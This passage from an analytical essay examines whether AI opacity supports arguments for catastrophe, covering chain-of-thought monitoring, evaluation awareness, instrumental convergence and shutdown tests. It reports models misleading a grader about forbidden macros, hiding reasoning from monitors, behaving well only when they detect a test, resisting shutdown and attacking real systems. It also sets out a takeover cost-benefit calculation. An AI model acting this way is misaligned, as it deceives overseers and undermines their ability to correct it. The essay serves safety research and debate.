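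The averages can also be unreliable, because some positions contribute mostly noise. In October 2026 Anthropic described a new version, the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters, calculates a table for each cluster and largely discards the clusters that give poor results. It recovered the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better than the original, though Anthropic asked readers to treat the result like a colleague's preliminary experiment.

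### Why written reasoning is informative

Anyone can read a model's chain of thought without special tools. It is informative because a standard language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces. If a problem needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as people do with long division. A model working on a hard enough problem therefore leaves a record of its work in language it learned from people.

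*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations, proposed checking a model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave. The researchers warned that this method would miss some misbehaviour and might not keep working. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took much the same view. It described written reasoning as a way to stop treating advanced AI as an impenetrable "black box", but warned that technical and commercial pressures could take this option away.

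The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. OpenAI tested how well monitors could identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour. Monitors that read the chain of thought did far better than those that had only the model's actions and final answers, and monitoring worked better when models reasoned for longer. OpenAI concluded that most leading reasoning models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable.

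A model can be influenced by something it never writes down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 instructions containing a snippet of code that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but descriptions of its activations did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions and altered the model's activations to match, it gave odd numbers more often. The effect was fragile and apparently couldn't be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface.

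A case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview was less artificial. The model was told not to use macros, which are shortcuts in a program. It used one anyway and added a line to the program saying it hadn't. According to the descriptions, it was treating the line as a way to mislead whatever was grading its work. Nothing it wrote revealed this, so someone reading only its reasoning would have had to check the program to catch the false statement.

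### Forty minutes of mathematics with no working

If models have to write down their reasoning only for problems they can't otherwise solve, better models will have to write down less. The AI Security Institute has measured how quickly this is happening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

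In one test, researchers gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write out any working. They measured each problem's difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The best earlier models had reached only about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates.

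A person can think through a fairly complicated plan in 40 minutes. But AI systems are strongest at mathematics, and the same model might manage much less when reasoning silently about people or events. Tasks that take a person days are far beyond the 40-minute level, so models still need to write out their reasoning for the hardest work. The Institute thinks monitoring remains useful, especially for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

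Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. 凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind has made a similar admission about Gemini 4 Argon.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) identifies better pre-training as one cause. Models that are better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without writing. Some changes to a network's architecture have the same effect. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that Astra uses one called recurrent depth. A network with recurrent depth passes its activations through some of its layers several times before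 it produces the next token. It can therefore take more steps without writing anything, which removes part of the reason that chains of thought were informative.

A model might also learn to control what its reasoning reveals. In March 2026 OpenAI reported a reassuring result: models were bad at following instructions about what to write in their chains of thought, and got worse with more post-training and longer reasoning. Its November study found that reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other models, can increase this control. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the effect depends on the kind of training, in which case developers have some influence over it. The Institute found that recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. It had no figures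 on how often models do this in ordinary use.

OpenAI acknowledges that a model's ability to reason without writing and its ability to control what it writes are imperfect indicators of how easily it can be monitored. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. But OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

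Companies could slow this down by rejecting architectures that make reasoning less visible, but a company that did so alone might fall behind. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned against a race into unmonitorability. He was one of the researchers who asked developers, in the 2025 position paper, to evaluate monitorability and report the results. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, companies now report this to the EU's AI Office. Regulators will learn from these reports how quickly the record of models' reasoning is disappearing, but reporting doesn't oblige anyone to preserve it.

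### Models that recognise a test

Tests of behaviour can be done without reading a model's thoughts, but they assume that the model behaves as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, undermines that assumption. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations of a certain kind but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, it will misbehave in 5% of all the tests. If it recognises nine in ten, it will misbehave in only 1%, a tenth of the rate in real use.

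When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly dropped to zero. According to *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. After researchers identified and subtracted a pattern in its activations that corresponded to being tested, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

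The true rate could be higher than 8%, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness, or lower, because altering a model's activations may disturb its behaviour in other ways. But zero was clearly wrong, and more testing by the same method would not have corrected it.

Models often don't mention that they suspect a test. In one run of Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 decided not to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning contained no hint of suspicion. But a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

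Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this kind of unspoken awareness in 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of ability. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, generated a description for each token, and counted the response as aware if any description referred to a test. As a control, they applied the same method to 50 real programming conversations. Two of these (4%) counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% in 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

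The researchers couldn't observe the model's beliefs directly, so they checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction when they changed the situation. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote test questions to look more like ordinary requests. It rose when they strengthened the pattern in the model's activations that represents being tested, and fell when they weakened it. The measure therefore probably tracks something real, but its percentages are only useful for comparisons. In the blackmail scenario, the model said it suspected a test more often than the descriptions suggested, apparently because the descriptions were based on only 50 tokens of a response thousands of tokens long.

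By the end of 2026, models' awareness of being tested was often explicit. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises tests in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without being sure of it or changing its behaviour, so the 96% doesn't show how often Mythos 5.2 did either. But if the thought occurs in nearly every test, researchers have almost no cases without it for comparison, so they can't easily tell from behaviour alone what difference it makes.

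Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only in exercises they had recognised as simulations, and might have refused in a real situation. But a model that is used to being tested may mistake a real situation for another test, as Mythos 5 did. Better tests would have to be realistic enough to fool the model, and models are getting better at telling tests from real situations.

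### Anthropic's change of priorities

These problems are part of why Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction. Its main aim used to be a full understanding of how neural networks work. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work that should improve safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months, and on research that examines models' thinking at a less detailed level.

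Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating activations into text is working well enough that Anthropic is building its production monitors on it. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. He also gives more urgent reasons for the change. Anthropic needs to find out why its models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and it expects models' outputs and written reasoning to become less informative.

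Google DeepMind's team made a similar move a year earlier. Two of the field's leading teams have now given up full explanation as their main goal, which suggests that it is unlikely to arrive soon, although Cammarata's work on neurons shows that some researchers are more hopeful. The teams may still think models are partly readable, and Lindsey argues that partial readings are now good enough to be worth using.

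### Which kinds of opacity are growing

Nobody can yet fully explain a large model's behaviour, so the modest claim about opacity is still true. The stronger claim, that AI is impossible to inspect, goes too far for current models, because auditors have found a hidden motive that researchers planted and suspicions that a model had but never mentioned. They have not shown that they could find a goal that arose by accident, that the model had no words for, or that a much more capable system was trying to hide.

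Activations are becoming easier to read, while written reasoning and behaviour in tests are becoming less informative. Jordan Taylor, one of the researchers behind the Institute's December report, said in May 2026 that in his personal view oversight was "not great, not terrible". He thought people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did something bad, for example from their chains of thought or their own admissions. He also thought the current situation might be "easy-mode", since more capable models would be better at subverting oversight and would do work that is harder for humans to understand.

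Progress in reading activations may not fully make up for less informative written reasoning and tests, because researchers use each method to check the others. The Russian answers became convincing evidence only when someone found the faulty training data. A description that attributes a suspicion to a model is easier to believe if the model sometimes states that suspicion. If models write down less of their reasoning and recognise nearly every test, researchers will depend more on descriptions of activations and have fewer ways to find out when those descriptions are wrong.

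## Whether the three claims together support the conclusion

As people usually state it, the argument goes like this:

1. AI systems will surpass human ability in nearly every field.
2. Their goals may have nothing to do with human goals.
3. Nobody can look inside them to check what their goals are.
4. Therefore, advanced AI will probably cause a catastrophe.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises, even if "intelligence" means the same thing throughout, which Müller and Cannon doubt. Suppose a superintelligence that nobody can inspect wants only to count the grains of sand on one beach. It fits all three premises, but if it counts the sand and then stops, it harms nobody. The second premise is also only about what may happen, which isn't enough to support a conclusion about what probably will.

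The argument needs premises more like these:

1. People build AI agents that are far better than they are at the tasks on which control depends.
2. Some of these agents are misaligned in ways that matter.
3. Their developers don't find out in time.
4. The agents' goals give them enough reason to take power from people.
5. They succeed, and people never regain control.

A capable, opaque system with strange goals is dangerous only if those goals lead it to act against people and it is able to win. The usual version of the argument includes neither condition.

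More careful versions of the argument add the missing steps. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses six premises about the period up to 2070: (1) it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some misaligned agents will seek power over people; (5) this will end in the disempowerment of humanity; and (6) that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

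*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) outlines the case in three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, the outcomes they aim for will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and such systems would be able to take control of the future. Opacity isn't a separate step in either version, but it matters because it makes misalignment harder to notice.

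AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a later version written mainly by Grace, assumes that nobody makes any special effort to reduce the risk. The argument is meant to help people decide whether to make that effort, so its conclusion is about what would happen without it. The conclusion is not a forecast, because some people are already working to reduce the risk.

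### Instrumental convergence

The argument that strange goals would lead to conflict with people usually relies on Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain things would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. For example, an agent whose final goal is to count grains of sand can't do so if someone switches it off, and won't if someone changes its goal to counting shells.

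Even a modest goal might lead an agent to want a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, then check again. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent will carry on if checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do, and the sand counter might likewise never stop.

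People could stop such an agent by switching it off, and they use resources that it wants. Bostrom argues that an AI whose goal was to calculate the digits of pi would cooperate with people for as long as that led to more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying them, it would turn on them at once, so its earlier good behaviour would have been very little evidence of how it would act later.

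Bostrom qualifies the thesis by saying that gathering resources makes most sense for an agent that can do it easily and has no serious rivals. If an agent faces others of similar power, he thinks strategic complications could change its reasons for gathering resources in ways that nobody yet fully understands.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that supporters of the thesis run together three different claims:

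- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many agents will probably pursue power.
- Many agents will probably pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The argument for catastrophe needs the last of these, but most of the support is for the first. Thorstad would find more money useful and is glad to receive a salary, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, Gallow says in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but that trying to become one isn't worth the time and the risk of failure.

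Gallow then tests the thesis under a favourable assumption, that an AI's desires are random. He finds that in a single choice between any two actions, the AI is equally likely to prefer either one. In a sequence of choices, he finds a bias towards actions that leave more choices for later, and another towards keeping the same desires. He finds no general bias towards survival or gathering resources, and concludes that the two biases he found support Bostrom's conclusion weakly at best.

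One-off choices are a hard test for the thesis, since power is meant to be used later. But the results for sequences of choices suggest that random desires alone won't produce an AI determined to conquer. Supporters have to explain what AI systems will want and what situations they will be in.

### Counting the ways to avoid shutdown

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove mathematically that most goals favour keeping options open. In a hypothetical example, an agent can let itself be shut down, or it can carry on and choose one of three other outcomes. Across all the ways of assigning four different values to these outcomes, shutdown has the highest value in a quarter of them, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other three quarters.

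Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown in the example with Dreamland, a place an agent can enter but never leave. Dreamland offers nine harmless activities, such as counting different flocks of sheep. Nine of the 12 outcomes are now in Dreamland, so by the same reasoning the agent would go there three quarters of the time. If that is right, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. But if a clever agent would treat all nine activities as much the same, counting outcomes is a poor way to predict what it will do, which also casts doubt on the result about shutdown.

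The counting argument for scheming has the same weakness. Thorstad points out that there are many ways to harm an old woman trying to cross the road, but that doesn't mean someone who helps her turned out that way by luck.

### Tarsney's partial defence

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends a more limited version of the thesis. Tarsney treats power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about or make more likely. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and that nobody knows anything about its goals except that it prefers some outcomes to others.

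If one position lets the agent do everything another would and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the extra options would help with any goal, as more money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose that position and would take some risk to reach it. This gives some support to the claim about survival, because an agent that is still running can usually choose to do nothing or to do other things.

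Real options are rarely so easy to rank. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each. An agent that likes nine of the outcomes and hates the tenth will prefer the first position, while an agent that likes only one will prefer the second. Neither position is more powerful for every goal, so predicting the choice requires some knowledge of the agent's goals.

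The difficulty mostly disappears if an agent could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to make almost any outcome almost certain. Such power would appeal to an agent with nearly any goal, unless it already expected to do very well or would have to give up too much in the attempt. Tarsney thinks the thesis may therefore be a good guide to how an AI would behave if it had a real chance of taking over, but a poor one if it were one AI among many in a world like the present one.

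Having power doesn't always mean someone else loses out. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, where everyone would go along with any toppings one of them suggested. Each friend has complete power over the pizza, and nobody is worse off for it. An AI's power would threaten people if the AI wanted something different from what they wanted and wouldn't defer to their wishes.

### When taking over is worth the risk

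The best reply to these criticisms is in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, a later essay by Carlsmith. He concedes that discussions of instrumental convergence, including some of his own, have been too vague. He argues that an AI will seek power only if it plans and cares about the results of its actions over a long enough period. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, has no time to break into other computers, even if more computing power would help. The AI also has to prefer its best way of seizing power to the best option that doesn't involve seizing power.

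For example, suppose an AI values cooperating with people at 60 points, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60%.

| Situation | Value of cooperating | Value of success | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| People give it more of what it wants | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| It dislikes the lying and theft involved | 60 | 75 | 80% |
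| Cooperation gets it almost nothing | 5 | 100 | 5% |

Developers can therefore reduce the danger without giving an AI perfect values. They can make a takeover harder, make cooperation more attractive or train the AI to dislike the means a takeover would require. Carlsmith observes that societies prevent most crime in much the same way, by making it difficult and teaching children that it is wrong.

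If an AI could take over easily and in many different ways, it would almost certainly succeed, and it could choose the method it disliked least. A slight preference for being in control would then be enough reason to try, so the argument would need only a weak version of instrumental convergence. Grace makes the same point with an example in which taking over is hard. Ruling the universe would help her find romance if it took no effort, but it is so difficult that she never considers it. Whether AI systems would find takeover similarly difficult depends largely on how far one of them gets ahead of everyone else.

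Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to stop any single AI from getting that far ahead, but mainly by relying on other powerful AI systems to restrain it. Those systems could join it, or they could all stop following instructions at about the same time.

### Evidence from shutdown tests

Real models sometimes avoid being shut down. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88–95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A firmer instruction cut Grok 4's rate to 2%. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply,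 the resistance disappeared.

Thorstad finds the original result unsurprising, since the models had instructions to finish a task that a shutdown would interrupt. But instrumental convergence predicts this result, because an agent that wants to finish a task has a reason to keep running until it's done. Reassuringly, a clear instruction usually outweighed that reason. None of the models was doing anything harmful, so the results are weak evidence about what a misaligned superintelligence would do with much more at stake.

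Thorstad also doubts that language models would pursue a goal regardless of the harm it caused. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cure for cancer, and it refused on moral grounds. But a model's answer to a question is poor evidence of how it will behave as an agent. In 2026, Mythos 5 attacked real systems to complete an exercise. The attack put a task ahead of other people's interests, but it was very far from an attempt to rule them.

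### What opacity adds

Opacity makes misalignment harder to catch, but it doesn't make a model misaligned or give it a reason to seize power.

Suppose 30% of new models are misaligned. A test catches 90% of the misaligned ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is misaligned after it passes is:

P(misaligned | pass) = (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.70) = 0.03 / 0.695 ≈ 4%

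The table gives the same calculation for 1,000 models, along with a weaker test that catches only 30% of the misaligned ones.

| | Test that catches 90% | Test that catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models that pass | 30 of 300 | 210 of 300 |
| Good models that pass | 665 of 700 | 665 of 700 |
| Chance that a passing model is misaligned | 4% | 24% |

A pass on the weak test is hardly better than no test at all. But the danger also depends on the share of models that were misaligned before testing. If that share were only 1%, fewer than 1% of the models that passed even the weak test would be misaligned. So opacity matters most to people who already have some reason to think that training often goes wrong.

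More tests help only if they make different mistakes. If a model passed the better test and then a second, equally good one whose mistakes were unrelated, the chance that it was misaligned would fall from 4% to about 0.5%. But if the 30 misaligned models passed the first test because they recognised it as a test, they may also recognise the second, in which case the chance would stay above 4%.

Opacity might also reduce the risk slightly, by making people less willing to use AI. Grace points out that employers have reason to avoid a system whose values they can't check, even if those values are good. So far this hasn't stopped AI companies from handing a growing share of their research to agents.

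### Multiplying the probabilities

All five premises of the repaired argument have to be true for the catastrophe to happen, so its probability is a product:

P(1 to 5) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1 to 3) × P(5 | 1 to 4)

The vertical bar means "given that". For example, P(3 | 1, 2) is the chance that developers miss the problem, given that they have built highly capable agents and that some are misaligned. In 2021, Carlsmith gave his six premises conditional probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

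The premises are not independent, so estimating the probability of each one separately and multiplying the results is a mistake. Suppose, in another invented example, that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy.

| | If alignment is hard | If alignment is easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is misaligned | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Its developers miss this | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| It takes power | 80% | 10% | 45% |
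| All three happen | 51% | 0.1% | 26% |

Multiplying the three averages gives 9%, about a third of the right answer. If the AI is misaligned, alignment is probably hard, so the chance that its developers miss the problem rises from 45% to 72%.

### How the claims depend on each other

As models become more capable, their written reasoning and their behaviour in tests tend to become less informative. But greater ability also makes better inspection tools possible, such as the describers that turn activations into English. It isn't clear whether models become easier or harder to inspect overall.

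Kraus thinks the most important reason for optimism may be that AI could speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI could help researchers see inside models, but say that seeing a problem doesn't fix it. They also think an AI clever enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell whether its solution was right. Kraus replies that it is hard to rule out an AI clever enough to have useful ideas and well enough aligned not to kill anyone.

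Current models provide some evidence for both sides. They are useful assistants because they are good at choosing experiments with easily checked results, but much of alignment research may depend on a kind of judgment they still lack.

Ability and values are also connected. Thorstad argues that training on a wider range of situations leaves less room for crude mistakes. For example, researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. A language model can explain why that would be a mistake. But a more capable model can also find more ways to earn a reward without doing what its developers wanted.

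Misalignment itself can make a model harder to inspect, because a scheming model has a reason to hide its goals and a well-meaning one doesn't. A test may therefore be much worse at detecting scheming, the flaw that matters most, than at detecting flaws on average.

Fast progress, like hard alignment in the example, is a reason why several of the premises could be true together. It would give developers less time to examine each model and make one company's system more likely to get far ahead of the rest.

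### Kraus's questions and Grace's quantities

In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Kraus identifies three questions that the book doesn't settle, each affecting a different part of the repaired argument. One is how difficult alignment is, which determines how likely the second premise is. Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computer systems, where small mistakes can be fatal. Kraus thinks such comparisons are informative but can mislead. For instance, nuclear weapons developed from ordinary explosives, while the predecessors of a superintelligence have mostly been fairly harmless chatbots.

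Grace thinks the important question is how close an AI's values have to be to human ones. People differ from one another, so an AI whose values fell within the human range might be no worse than a stranger in the same position. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile. An AI whose values left out boredom, for example, might repeat one perfect moment for ever. Grace replies that a face without a nose also looks terribly wrong, but image generators that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. Her comparison is encouraging about what training can teach, but less so about a superintelligence, because it would have options that nobody in its training data had.

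When Kraus asks whether a misaligned AI would win, the question concerns the fifth premise. In the book's story, an AI called Sable gets past one obstacle after another. Kraus reads the story as a list of things people could improve, such as security at AI companies and biology laboratories. Cheap language models could also check a powerful AI's messages and memory for signs of a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to side with each other against people, but Kraus answers that imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent this on a large scale.

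Grace adds that the basic case seems to prove too much. Corporations pursue goals, can do far more than any individual, and don't share all of humanity's values, but few people expect them to cause human extinction. Supporters can reply that corporations are made of people, who can refuse orders, and aren't clever or single-minded enough to cause extinction. They then need evidence that AI will differ enough from corporations in ability, coherence and independence to do so.

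Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from weaker systems will carry over to a superintelligence, because no one can safely test an AI that could kill everyone. They compare relying on those lessons to testing a spacecraft only on Earth and expecting it to survive near Mars. Kraus doubts that there will be such a sharp divide between weaker systems and a superintelligence. If ability grows gradually, each generation of AI could help make the next one safer.

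In the story about Sable, nobody suspects that an AI is behind the attacks. But in 2026, AI companies discovered and disclosed that their agents had attacked outside systems. This supports Kraus's view that people will notice warning signs. Unlike Sable, though, those agents weren't trying to hide.

### Whether a modest probability is enough

None of these critics has shown that the risk is negligible. Grace considers it a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. Kraus writes that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high. Tarsney thinks a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent tending to seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

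If a catastrophe would kill all 8.3 billion people, a 5% chance of it amounts to an average of 415 million deaths. Reducing the chance to 4% would prevent an average of 83 million deaths, even without counting future generations.

That calculation is only as reliable as the 5% estimate. Thorstad argues that the attention governments now give to existential risk requires an equally strong argument, and he doesn't think the argument from power-seeking is strong enough. Pointing out that nobody has ruled out a disaster isn't enough, since the same is true of most imaginable disasters. Carlsmith's estimate is better because it breaks the risk into steps that people can dispute one by one, but the probability assigned to each step is still a judgment.

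AI Impacts points out that the right response to a modest risk also depends on how much people can do about it and on what other problems they face. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop all research that could lead to superintelligence, which would also delay any good such systems might do. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could reasonably reject the treaty and still want much better tests. In the invented example, replacing the weak test with the better one cuts the chance that a passing model is misaligned from 24% to 4%. If only 3% of models were misaligned to begin with, the better test would still cut that chance from about 2% to 0.3%.
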